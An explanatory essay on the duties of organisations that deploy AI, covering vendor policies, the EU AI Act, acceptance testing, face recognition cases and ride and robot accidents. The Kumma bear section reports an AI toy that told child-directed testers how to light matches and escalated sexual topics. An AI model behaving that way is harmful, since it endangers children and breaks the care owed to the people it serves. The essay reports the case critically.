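Anthropic also has rules for machines that act on its models' output without human approval and that can move among people or strike them. These rules would cover the museum's robot if it ran on Claude. A qualified person would have to be able to watch the robot and stop it at any time, and it would have to stop or hold a safe state if it lost its connection to Anthropic. Any limits on speed, force or reach needed to keep it safe would have to work independently of the model. The robot maker can build in these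 limits, but the museum will usually have to provide the qualified person.

Many of the museum's visitors are children. OpenAI bans exposing anyone under 18 to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic sexual or violent material. Anthropic asks organisations whose products children use directly to add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. It may supply a child-safety system prompt (instructions that a model receives before each conversation), but warns that such measures can fail. It audits these organisations periodically and may suspend those that repeatedly break the rules. Age checks make little sense in a hall full of families, so the museum would have to rely on filters and staff.

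These contracts prohibit some uses that the AI Act allows. A shop's face recognition camera can be lawful as a high-risk system, but OpenAI bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. A robot that detected boredom from visitors' faces would break Anthropic's policy, which allows emotion recognition only for medical or safety reasons.

Restrictions on testing could get in the way of safety. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get round its safeguards. Anthropic also bans such attempts unless it has authorised them in advance. Asking a chatbot the questions that visitors ask is surely ordinary use. But if the museum wants its staff to try to provoke the chatbot into obscenity before a children's day, it should get written permission first.

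Developers also change their policies. An earlier update from Anthropic limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs, but the current policy does not. OpenAI announced its latest changes on 21 October, thirty days before they took effect, so a deployer that reads the policy once a year could be relying on an outdated version for most of that year.

### The Kumma bear

Kumma is a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, a company based in Singapore. It originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published test results for Kumma and three other AI toys. Walker, in *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*, reports that the bear sometimes talked to testers about knives, matches and sex. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), it explained how to find and light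 matches. When testers raised a single sexual topic, the bear quickly became more graphic and introduced new sexual ideas.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. OpenAI said its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer using its API (the interface that connects other companies' software to its models), and that it monitors and enforces those rules (FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

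By December FoloToy was selling the bear on its website again at the same price of $99, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

The usage policy let OpenAI withdraw its model quickly, but it did much less to protect children, because FoloToy could go to another supplier. OpenAI monitors its service, but the suspension came only after an outside group reported the problem. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, said in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix".

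A nursery that put Kumma in its play corner would have been a deployer. It could have found the problem as PIRG did, by talking to the bear for a while. If it had bought another Kumma in December, it would have needed to repeat the test, because the new bear used a different AI model.

### When a deployer becomes a developer

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

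A shop that puts its logo on a face recognition system becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. Article 25 does not apply to a museum that renames its ticket chatbot, because the chatbot is not high-risk.

An organisation that deploys an AI system can become its provider by using it for a new purpose, even without changing the software. If a museum's managers use its ticket chatbot to rank applicants for a gallery job, the museum becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

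The boundary is less clear when staff use a general AI assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, does not settle that case and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules. The worry still seems fair, since a college should not become an AI provider just because a teacher used an assistant to draft exam questions.

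The original developer must normally help the new provider, including with technical documentation and access for testing. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the developer need not help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A museum that ignored such a clause would have to show, without the developer's help, that its recruitment system met the Act's requirements.

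A substantial modification is a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, which is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the developer assessed it. The law then treats the modified system as a new one that needs its own assessment. Because the definition depends partly on what the developer planned for, the same change can be routine for one product and substantial for another. CERRE points out that developers can decide how broad to make the first assessment, and that a broad one lets deployers change more without needing a new assessment.

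### Six common changes

The Commission is still preparing guidelines on Article 25, so how it applies to particular changes is partly guesswork. CERRE considers changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and human oversight. The table uses similar reasoning for the college's marking tool. Except where noted, it assumes that the developer planned only for history papers written in English by sixteen-year-olds.

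| Change | College probably remains a deployer | College may become the provider |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Asks for shorter comments on each paper | Tells the tool to recommend which applicants to admit |
| Document retrieval: the model looks things up in the deployer's files | Adds this year's marking scheme, as the instructions allow | Adds attendance records, which then influence marks |
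| Fine-tuning: further training on the deployer's examples | Follows a procedure that the developer assessed in advance | Trains the model on ten years of the college's own marks |
| Removed filter | Turns off a filter on slang in comments, as the instructions allow | Turns off the check that sends doubtful papers to a teacher |
| New language | Marks in a second language that the developer had assessed | Marks papers written in French without any such assessment |
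| New audience | Adds another class of sixteen-year-olds | Marks eleven-year-olds' papers |

The change from marking to admissions is the clearest example, because Annex III lists the two uses separately. CERRE thinks a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed substantial.

It is much less certain that extending a system to a new audience counts as a substantial modification. CERRE discusses a retailer that extends a recruitment tool from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises, without new data or functions, and does not settle whether this change is substantial. Using a system in a new language raises a similar doubt. But the intended purpose includes the context of use, so the college would be in a weaker position if the instructions specified the language and age group.

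Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new general-purpose model, which carries separate duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one third of the original model's training computation, which a college is unlikely to come near.

None of the six changes would make the museum the provider of a high-risk chatbot unless the chatbot also acquired a high-risk purpose. The museum would still owe its visitors reasonable care, and Article 25 does not always cover the most dangerous changes. Moving the robot from an evening event for adults to a hall full of nine-year-olds alters no software, but it greatly increases the chance that the arm will hit a child in the face.

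Machinery law may matter more for the robot. CERRE notes that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a similar definition of substantial modification. CERRE's rule of thumb for EU product law is to ask whether a change goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures. Giving the robot a long wooden pointer might well meet that test.

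### The Orlando FreeFall

On 24 March 2022 Tyre Sampson, aged 14, fell to his death from the Orlando FreeFall, a 430-foot drop tower in Florida. Each of its 30 seats had an over-the-shoulder harness and a sensor that detected whether the harness was low enough. The ride was not supposed to start if the gap between any harness and its seat was too wide.

The state hired an engineering firm, Quest Engineering & Failure Analysis, to investigate. CNN's *The 'mis-adjustment' of a harness sensor contributed to a teen's deadly fall* reports that the firm found somebody had moved the sensors on two seats, including Tyre's, after they were installed. On the unaltered seats, the largest gap that still turned on the safety lights averaged 3.33 inches. On Tyre's seat it was 7.19 inches, and force could have widened it to as much as 10. His harness was still down and locked when the ride stopped. The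 altered sensor had allowed the safety lights at the seat and on the control panel to come on as if he were secure.

Funtime, the ride's maker, set a maximum rider weight of 130 kilograms (about 287 pounds) in its manual. Tyre weighed 383 pounds, according to the autopsy reported by Fortune (2022). Funtime also instructed staff to check that large guests fitted the seat and the bracket. If they did not, the manual said "Do not let this person ride", as quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando FreeFall rider death*.

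Quest did not establish who had moved the sensors, when or why. Geraldine Thompson, a state legislator, presumed that the aim was to admit larger riders. The state's final findings in November 2022 supported her, because attendants had instructions to seat larger guests in seats 1 and 2 (News4JAX, 2022). The state also found that staff had minimal training and that no training manual existed. None of the staff running the ride had seen the maker's manual or received an operating document of the kind ASTM F770 requires.

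The state sought a $250,000 fine and a permanent ban on ride permits for the operator, Orlando Slingshot. The company acknowledged "improper employee conduct", according to ClickOrlando (2022), but challenged at least 20 parts of the state's findings. It denied knowing about the adjustments and denied that they broke the maker's guidelines (FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando Free Fall owner, Slingshot Group, appeals state fine*). Quest called the moved sensor the primary reason Tyre was not properly secured, but warned that many other things might have contributed and recommended a full review of the ride's design.

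A museum could easily make the same kind of mistake with its robot. Suppose the robot freezes whenever somebody comes within a metre of it. In August the hall is packed, the robot hardly moves all day, and families complain. A member of staff reduces the distance to thirty centimetres. The robot starts working again, its status light is green, and nobody else on the staff can tell that anything has changed, but its arm can now reach a child before it stops.

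The maker may let users change that setting without having tested every value. The museum should ask the maker which values it has tested, allow only a named person to change the setting, and keep a record of each change. Using a value outside the tested range could also make it harder to hold the maker liable after an accident.

Staff may want to loosen a chatbot's filters for equally understandable reasons. A filter on violent content might stop the museum's chatbot from explaining how a tyrannosaur killed its prey. Turning the filter off would fix this but could also let the chatbot describe other kinds of violence to children. The museum would do better to ask the chatbot company for an exception covering predators and test it before visitors use the chatbot.

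### Instructions too vague to follow

Suppose the robot's instructions read, in full, "Use in suitable indoor spaces with appropriate supervision." The museum could argue that almost anything it did complied, and after an accident the maker could argue that the museum had not followed the instructions.

For a high-risk system, such instructions would breach Article 13. Vagueness can also affect how the law classifies a product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything will count as high-risk unless its developer consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. This gives developers a reason to be precise, but the museum still does not know whether the robot can safely stand on a ramp.

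The museum should write to the maker with questions that have definite answers, such as what is the steepest slope on which the maker has tested the robot, how close a child may stand, and which software version the answers cover. Asking whether the robot is "safe for museums" would probably produce another vague reply.

The museum should then write its own rules for the hall, following the stricter reading wherever the maker's instructions can be read two ways, and ask the maker to correct those rules. A small museum may get no reply from a large robot company, but it should not treat silence as approval. If the maker cannot say what the steepest slope it tested was, it may well not have tested the robot on slopes at all. The museum can still use the robot in ways that do not depend on the missing answers, perhaps on a flat floor behind a barrier well beyond the reach of its arm. If the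 robot would be no use under those limits, the museum should not hire it.

### Instructions that only shift blame

A robot's instructions might forbid using it within three metres of any person, while the maker's brochure shows it shaking hands with young children. Any customer who used the robot as advertised would break the instructions, and the maker could then blame the customer for an accident.

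Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a developer similarly cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. The guidelines cover only classification, not compensation, but a court deciding a compensation claim might also give little weight to terms that forbid a use the developer advertises.

The museum would be taking a risk if it decided for itself that the limit exists only to protect the maker. The weight limit on the Orlando FreeFall deserved to be taken seriously, even though a limit that turns away paying customers can also look overcautious.

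A genuine limit is usually based on a reason or a test result, and a customer can respect it and still use the product for its advertised purpose. Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person be able to watch and stop a robot is strict, but a museum can meet it by training and paying an attendant. OpenAI's rules on minors were also reasonable for FoloToy, which could have tested its bear's conversation before selling it to families. By contrast, a rule that staff must approve every answer about opening hours would defeat the purpose of a chatbot.

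The museum should ask the robot's maker why it chose three metres and whether it will approve closer contact in writing, with conditions. If the maker agrees, the museum can follow the revised instructions. If it refuses, the museum should either keep visitors three metres away, perhaps by putting the robot on a platform with a loudspeaker, or cancel the hire. Letting visitors closer anyway would expose them to whatever danger the limit was meant to prevent, and the instructions would be evidence that the museum had been warned. The museum also should not sign a contract that promises a distance it can't keep, especially one with an indemnity that makes it cover the maker's losses if it breaks that promise.

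## Inspection: what a deployer can check before the public is let in

A museum can follow the robot maker's instructions exactly and still put a dangerous robot in front of visitors, because the maker never tested it in that hall. The museum therefore has to inspect the robot itself or find somebody who can. "Inspection" can mean four different jobs: reading the developer's evidence, running an acceptance test (the deployer's own trial of the system, on its own site and tasks, before opening to the public), commissioning an independent audit, and repeating checks after opening.

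A deployer can do all four without seeing inside the model, although each job then leaves something out.

| Job | What it can find from outside | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's evidence | Missing tests, tests of an older version, test conditions unlike the deployer's | Anything the developer did not test or did not report |
| Acceptance test | Common failures on this site, with these staff | Rare failures |
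| Independent audit | Gaps in how people chose, built and manage the system | Whatever lies outside the auditor's brief |
| Repeated checks after opening | Effects of updates, wear, patterns across thousands of real uses | Harm to the visitors who come before the check |

Reading the vendor's documents is the easiest check, and many deployers do nothing more. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes about a dozen organisations whose readiness for the AI Act Sharma assessed as a consultant. Many assumed that the hard part was the vendor's job. Sharma argues that a vendor's certificates cannot replace the deployer's own evidence of what happens on its premises. He makes his living from such assessments, but he is right about this. If the chatbot company reports that 98% of answers were correct, the museum still needs to know who asked the questions, which version answered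 them and who decided what counted as correct. It also needs to know how the chatbot answers questions about the museum's own building, which the company has probably never tested.

### The arithmetic of an acceptance test

A chatbot that correctly answers all 300 of the museum staff's test questions could still have a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, its chance of answering any one question correctly is 0.99, so its chance of answering all 300 correctly is 0.99^300, or about one in twenty.

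Statisticians put this the other way round. After 300 trials without a failure, the museum can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The shortcut is the "rule of three": divide three by the number of trials. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to minus three.)

If 10,000 visitors a day each ask one question, a 1% failure rate means 100 wrong answers a day. The 1% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test result, and the real rate may be far lower. To bring the limit down to one wrong answer a day, the staff would have to ask 30,000 questions without a failure. If they ask 300 and find one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 160 wrong answers a day.

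Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Telling a hundred visitors a day the wrong closing time for the café is a nuisance, but a robot arm that hit even one visitor in ten thousand would be intolerable. Acceptance tests measure common, mild failures well but are poor at ruling out rare, serious ones. For the arm, the museum should rely mainly on barriers and on speed and force limits that the language model cannot override, and use the trials to check that these work.

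### When a trial resembles real use

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and resemble what visitors will do. Three hundred ways of asking when the museum opens amount to little more than one trial. Tests written by staff are also a poor match for real use, because staff know the building and write in full sentences, while visitors ask where "the big fish" is, misspell words and write in Polish.

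An overall average can hide failures on the questions that matter most. If only six of the 300 questions concern wheelchair access, six right answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on that subject (using the exact calculation, because the rule of three is too crude for so few trials). The museum should take most of its questions from real emails and front-desk enquiries, then add a separate batch on subjects where a wrong answer could hurt somebody. It should count the two batches separately, because a deliberately difficult batch helps find faults but gives a misleading estimate of how often ordinary visitors will meet them.

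A test in an empty hall is a poor guide to how the robot will behave on a Saturday with two hundred children. The museum should not use children to test whether the arm hits people, but staff can imitate some of the crowd by walking up the ramp in a group, crouching to a child's height, shouting over one another and holding a foam tube where a head might be. The attendant who will work beside the robot should take part, because the museum also needs to test whether she can reach the stop button in time.

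After an update, the count of trials starts again from zero. Once the June update had made its robot livelier, the museum had no trials of the version that visitors were meeting. The new version might well be better, but the old results cannot establish that. They are still useful for comparison, since staff can repeat the same questions and movements and see what has changed. If repeating all 300 trials takes too long, 60 without a failure bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 5%. That may be enough if the robot stays behind a barrier, but it is too high if the robot shakes hands with visitors.

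### Buying face recognition without checking it

Two face recognition cases show what a deployer should find out about a system it has bought. In 2017, South Wales Police began a trial in which cameras scanned people in public places and software called NeoFace Watch compared their faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged the practice, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on several grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors*.

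One ground was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to properly consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. It would apply to a council-run museum but not to an ordinary shop. The duty concerns how an authority reaches its decision, not what it decides. An authority that lacks the relevant information must get it.

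The lower court had thought the police did enough, partly because an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal disagreed because people also misidentify strangers, and the officer's review did not show the force whether its software was biased.

The lower court had also relied on a constable's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, so he saw no racial bias. He saw none based on gender either, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% of those for men. (A number of the women's false alerts came from just two people on the watchlist.)

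His figures covered only people who had set off an alert. To protect privacy, the force deleted almost everyone else's data straight away, so nobody knew who had walked past. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 white people and 300 people from other groups, the three false alerts outside the white group would mean a false alert rate about five times the white rate. With different numbers of passers-by, the same three alerts could be evidence of no bias.

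The manufacturer, NEC, would not release details of the faces on which it had trained the software. One of its managers gave evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to tell whether the software was biased. The court accepted that commercial secrecy "may be understandable", but said this did not excuse the police, who had never tried to satisfy themselves "either directly or by way of independent verification". The force was only running a trial, but the judges thought that getting the information was, if anything, more important before or during a trial.

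The court did not find that the software was biased, and the only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. It also accepted that the duty requires only reasonable steps. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as a choice about whether the government or the person affected must carry the burden of testing. The court put much of that burden on the government, which seems right, because Bridges had no cameras, no watchlist and no contract with NEC.

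The police could have tested the software without seeing NEC's data. They could have recruited volunteers from each group, put some of their photographs on a test watchlist and had them all walk past the cameras. They would then have known how many people from each group the system had scanned. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so a fair test needs many volunteers from every group, not just a large total.

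The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded similar checks from Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC was enforcing a general ban on unfair business practices. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy. Rite Aid should have asked, since the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications in the contract. Rite Aid then ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how many alerts were false. When it changed vendors, it again asked for no evidence of accuracy.

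Rite Aid's rules required evenly lit photographs of people facing the camera, but staff regularly added blurry or badly lit ones to the database. An executive complained that one picture had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day somebody uploaded it. Staff were supposed to get an hour or two of training, but the company almost never verified that they had. The training materials mostly covered how to use the app, with little or nothing about false alerts. The alerts generally left out the system's confidence score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

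Rite Aid also required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but they failed to do so for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx added a picture that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts, all of which were bad matches. Employees acting on another false alert stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

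Anyone at Rite Aid with a list of alerts and a map could have seen that something was wrong without knowing how the software worked. The case is therefore more useful to a museum than Bridges, where the missing information was harder to get. A museum can likewise read a week of chatbot conversations and notice that visitors keep repeating a question because the first answer made no sense.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. Rite Aid must delete the photographs it collected and any algorithms derived from them. It must assess the risks of any other automated biometric surveillance system in writing, and test the system, before using it on customers and every year afterwards. The tests must "materially replicate" the conditions of actual use, measure how often the system is wrong, and check whether the error rate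 varies with characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Rite Aid must also keep its staff trained, and it must not use a system without sound scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate.

The order binds only Rite Aid, but other deployers could copy much of it. Rite Aid's contracts must require vendors to hand over whatever information the risk assessment needs, a term that would have helped South Wales Police in particular. A buyer has the best chance of getting that promise before it signs. If the vendor refuses, the buyer at least knows it must do its own testing or find another vendor.

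### Dreamworld and the whole risk

A machine can pass its inspections even if nobody has considered everything that could go wrong with it. On 25 October 2016, a water pump failed on the Thunder River Rapids Ride at Dreamworld, a theme park on Australia's Gold Coast. A raft carrying guests collided with another raft, and Cindy Low, Kate Goodchild, Luke Dorsett and Roozbeh Araghi died.

*Inquest into the deaths of Kate Louise Goodchild, Luke Jonathan Dorsett* (McDougall, 2020), the Queensland coroner's findings, covers Dreamworld's maintenance, training, modifications and outside audits. The coroner found no evidence that Dreamworld had ever properly assessed the ride's risks in its 30 years of operation, according to accomnews' *Scathing coroner recommends Dreamworld for prosecution*. One hazard was a large gap at the end of the conveyor that carried the rafts, where a person could be crushed.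 According to Clayton Utz's *The Dreamworld tragedy* (2020), the coroner thought a competent person would easily have identified such hazards "had one ever been commissioned" to assess the ride.

Yet an engineer, Mr Polley, had inspected Dreamworld's rapids ride and certified it without seeing any logbooks. He told the inquest that it was "structurally and mechanically safe". The Blayney Chronicle's *Dreamworld had no logbooks for rapids ride* reports that employees had assured him that maintenance was taking place. He did not know that Dreamworld had built the ride itself, and he was not sure whether he had ever watched it run. Outside auditors had also visited. A copy of the findings on Parkz, a theme park forum, records that managers from three departments considered the auditors' reports, and that one auditor apparently had no formal engineering qualifications.

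Even if Polley was right about the structure and the mechanics, his certificate could not show what would happen to a raft full of people if a pump stopped, because a structural inspection is a search for parts that may break. That question needs a risk assessment, in which the assessor assumes that something has already gone wrong and works out who would be hurt, what would prevent it and how quickly staff would have to react.

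The park's owner, Ardent Leisure, pleaded guilty to three safety offences and paid a A$3.6 million fine. It had put resources into safety and made some improvements over the years, according to the sentencing remarks in the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor's *Ardent Leisure Limited fined $3.6M over Dreamworld fatalities*. But investigators of earlier incidents on the ride had mostly blamed operators for not following procedures, and the company continued to rely too heavily on procedures. Someone assessing the whole ride might have asked why a single operator error could be so dangerous.

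Dreamworld had built the ride it ran, so it had less excuse than a museum that rents a robot. The museum could still collect separate approvals for the battery, the motors and the language model, none of which would cover a robot that loses its internet connection at the top of a ramp with its arm out while the attendant is at lunch. Somebody has to work through such combinations with the attendant, using the maker's answers. This requires imagination and knowledge of the hall more than knowledge of robotics, although an engineer should check any answer that depends on the force of the arm.

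### The assessment that Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some deployers to carry out a broad assessment of this sort, called a fundamental rights impact assessment, though it concerns people's rights more than machines. The requirement covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for most of the high-risk systems in Annex III that they deploy. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

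An ambulance service that uses AI to sort calls would therefore have to do the assessment, and so would a public college that uses AI to mark exams. The museum would not, because neither its chatbot nor its robot has a use listed in Annex III. A private shop that searches its customers' faces for suspected shoplifters would not normally have to do one either, even though its system is high-risk. So a European chain like Rite Aid might have no duty under Article 27, which is strange given what the FTC alleged. Data protection law may still require the shop to assess the risks to its customers.

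The version of Article 27 that the EU adopted in 2024 lists six things the assessment must contain. The ambulance service would have to describe the process in which it will use the call sorter, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It would also have to set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what the service will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The 2024 version also requires the deployer to finish the assessment before first use, send the results to the national authority and update the assessment when something in it changes. The Omnibus has since simplified the duty, which starts in December 2027.

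A useful assessment of the call sorter would cover callers who speak little English, callers who are choking and cannot speak, and children calling on behalf of a parent. It would also cover what happens when the software ranks one of them too low.

Nothing in the list requires a test, so a deployer could fill in all six parts from the developer's documents and its own intentions. In similar cases it may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. This saves work when the cases are similar, but it could otherwise repeat the failure at Chester-le-Street, where the faxed page described a different structure. The ambulance service should therefore attach results from testing the software on recordings of its own past calls, including how the software ranked each group.

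### What an outside auditor can add

Staff who chose a system may find it hard to see its faults, and they have reasons not to look. An outside assessor has fewer such reasons, but there is little agreement on how to assess an AI system as a whole. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer one method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They borrow the word "assurance" from accounting. In their usage, an audit mostly examines a system's results after launch, while assurance also examines how people built and introduced it, starting as early as possible.

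The assessor first works out who was responsible for what at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring, and interviews those people using prepared questions. The assessor also collects documents, data and code, then scores each part of the work on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate scores for the process and its outcome. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements. The lowest grade is for systems the assessor did not have enough access to examine properly.

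The researchers tried the method on a tool that tagged business documents for a large private firm and on one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed eleven people who had worked on or with the tools. Six specialists in auditing, assurance or governance also commented after a ten-minute presentation.

The interviews revealed some serious problems. The firm had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. A technical test would probably have missed both problems. Most of the specialists thought the method was comprehensive and expected professionals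 to be able to use it.

This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues admit. They applied their own method to only two systems, one of which the firm had already withdrawn, and did not collect the data, performance results or documents that the method calls for. The pilots therefore tested the interviews much more than the scoring of outcomes. Nobody has yet checked whether a system becomes safer after such an assessment. The accounting firm PwC, which could sell this kind of service, sponsors the centre that helped to fund the research.

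The method also suits a museum less well than an organisation that builds its own tools. Three of the specialists wanted changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as a separate role for integrators. An assessor hired by the museum could interview the attendant and the manager who chose the robot, but probably nobody at the model supplier, and might then have to give a grade of "inadequate access". That result would still be worth the fee, because the museum would have learned that an expert could not vouch for the robot either, which is a good reason to keep visitors further away from it. But one specialist could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, so museums are unlikely to volunteer in large numbers.

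### Can a small deployer test anything?

A village museum with two paid staff may object that these checks are for police forces and pharmacy chains. It has no statistician and no spare money, so a duty to test could mean that only large institutions get to use AI.

A basic test takes little time. At a minute each, 300 questions take five hours, and the museum's volunteers can judge answers about their building better than any outside expert. Walking round a hired robot with a foam tube for an hour costs almost nothing. A small museum's mistakes also reach fewer people. If 50 visitors a day ask one question each, a failure rate of 1% means one wrong answer every two days, and staff can put a notice by the door when they find a mistake.

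The objection is stronger for bias, rare failures and anything inside the model, which a small museum cannot test, but the museum can still choose uses where those matter less. A chatbot that only quotes the museum's access page needs much less testing than one that composes its own answers. A museum that cannot spare anyone for a day to try out a robot probably cannot spare an attendant to watch it all summer.

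Small deployers could also share the work. If twenty museums use the same version of a chatbot and each asks 300 different questions without finding a failure, together they have 6,000 trials, and the limit falls from 1% to 0.05%. A museum association could maintain a common set of questions, including the ones that children ask. The pooled figure applies only to what the museums have in common, such as how the model talks to a nine-year-old, and not to local details such as one museum's goods ramp. It is invalid if each museum runs different settings. Developers might also tune their products to a published set of questions, so the association should keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

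Certification would relieve museums of more of the technical work, because a specialist body would test the product once for everybody. Its main weakness is that a certificate covers one version and a limited set of hazards, as Polley's did, and an overnight update can make it obsolete. The developer also usually pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Certification makes most sense for parts that updates do not change. If the limiter on the arm's force is separate from the language model, the limiter's certificate remains valid when the model is updated. Museums should ask for that certificate first.

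An inspector who visits museums would see the ramp and the school party, which certification and a shared list of questions cannot cover. But even for rides, state inspectors visit only a small selection each year. A new inspectorate for AI in public places would start with fewer people and no established method, and the software might change the day after a visit. Its inspectors would do the most good by visiting places with large crowds and moving machines, and by telling other sites what they found. A museum whose only AI is a ticket chatbot would gain little more from a visit than from spending a day testing the chatbot with its own questions.

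## Supervision: watching and stopping a system in use

Acceptance tests are bad at finding rare, serious failures, so some of them will first appear in front of visitors. Supervision means dealing with these failures when they happen. Supervisors need to be able to notice that something is going wrong, understand what it means, and stop the system in time. An attendant who sees the robot's arm swing towards a child and knows what is about to happen still can't stop it if they have left the stop button in the office.

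Acting in time is often the hardest part. Suppose the attendant takes one second to notice a movement and press the button, and the arm takes another half second to stop. If a full swing takes 0.4 seconds, the arm hits the child before the attendant presses the button. For fast movements, the attendant has to act before they start, by clearing the space or not letting the robot begin.

### Live control, samples and being on call

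Organisations commonly supervise systems in three ways. Under live control, a person watches one system continuously and can stop it at once. Under sample review, staff read records of some of the system's actions afterwards. Under on-call supervision, a person does not watch the system but responds when a visitor, a colleague or the system raises an alarm.

Only live control can stop a robot's arm before it hits someone. Live control isn't worth the effort for the ticket chatbot, since nobody can read thousands of conversations as they happen and most mistakes there do little harm. Checking samples suits the chatbot better, but it finds common errors much faster than rare ones. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and staff read 100 of them at random, an error that affects one answer in a thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing in the day's sample. Staff would take about ten days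 on average to find it, and by then about a hundred visitors would have received the wrong answer. Staff should therefore read every answer that mentions wheelchairs, allergies or fire exits, and take a random sample of the rest.

Being on call works only if somebody notices the problem and calls. A visitor who gets an obscene reply will probably complain, but one whom the chatbot sends to the wrong entrance may assume that she misread the sign and not report it.

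A person driving a robot by remote control often lacks live control of it, because they are thinking about the next move in the routine and may be watching the robot rather than the children behind it.

### Injuries at robot shows in China

Humanoid robot shows became common in Chinese malls, parks and science museums in 2025 and 2026, and several spectators were injured. Almost all the known facts come from news reports and people with a stake in disputes over the injuries.

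On 12 November 2025 a kindergarten class visited the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. One child's mother, who later watched the security footage several times, described what happened in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The children were standing around a humanoid robot when its operator brought it closer. The robot took two steps forward, lifted a leg and spun, and its foot hit her five-year-old daughter in the mouth. The girl had not moved. She lost four milk teeth, two of them in the following weeks, and needed three stitches. By August 2026 she had had five rounds of laser treatment for the scar.

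The museum said the operator, a contractor's employee who worked full-time at the museum, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It also said the robot was still in rehearsal. The Yangcheng Evening News reports that the act opened to the public a month later. According to the family, there was no barrier, warning line or attendant, and nobody would show them the operator's training records or the robot's logs. The family settled with the museum and its contractor in August 2026.

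According to the museum, the robot did what its operator told it to do. On that account, he could hardly have missed the ring of small children around it, but he did not understand how far its kick would reach. Nobody could have stopped the kick once it began. Without the logs, outsiders can't rule out a fault in the robot. But whoever let a kindergarten class stand around it during a rehearsal also failed, because the rehearsal was in effect an acceptance test with children in place of the foam tube.

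In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage behind a safety line at a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province, and staff repeatedly warned people to keep back, according to Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026). Some children climbed over the line to touch the robots, and one robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts routine. The rental firm said the robot could not stop the routine in time once it had received its command.

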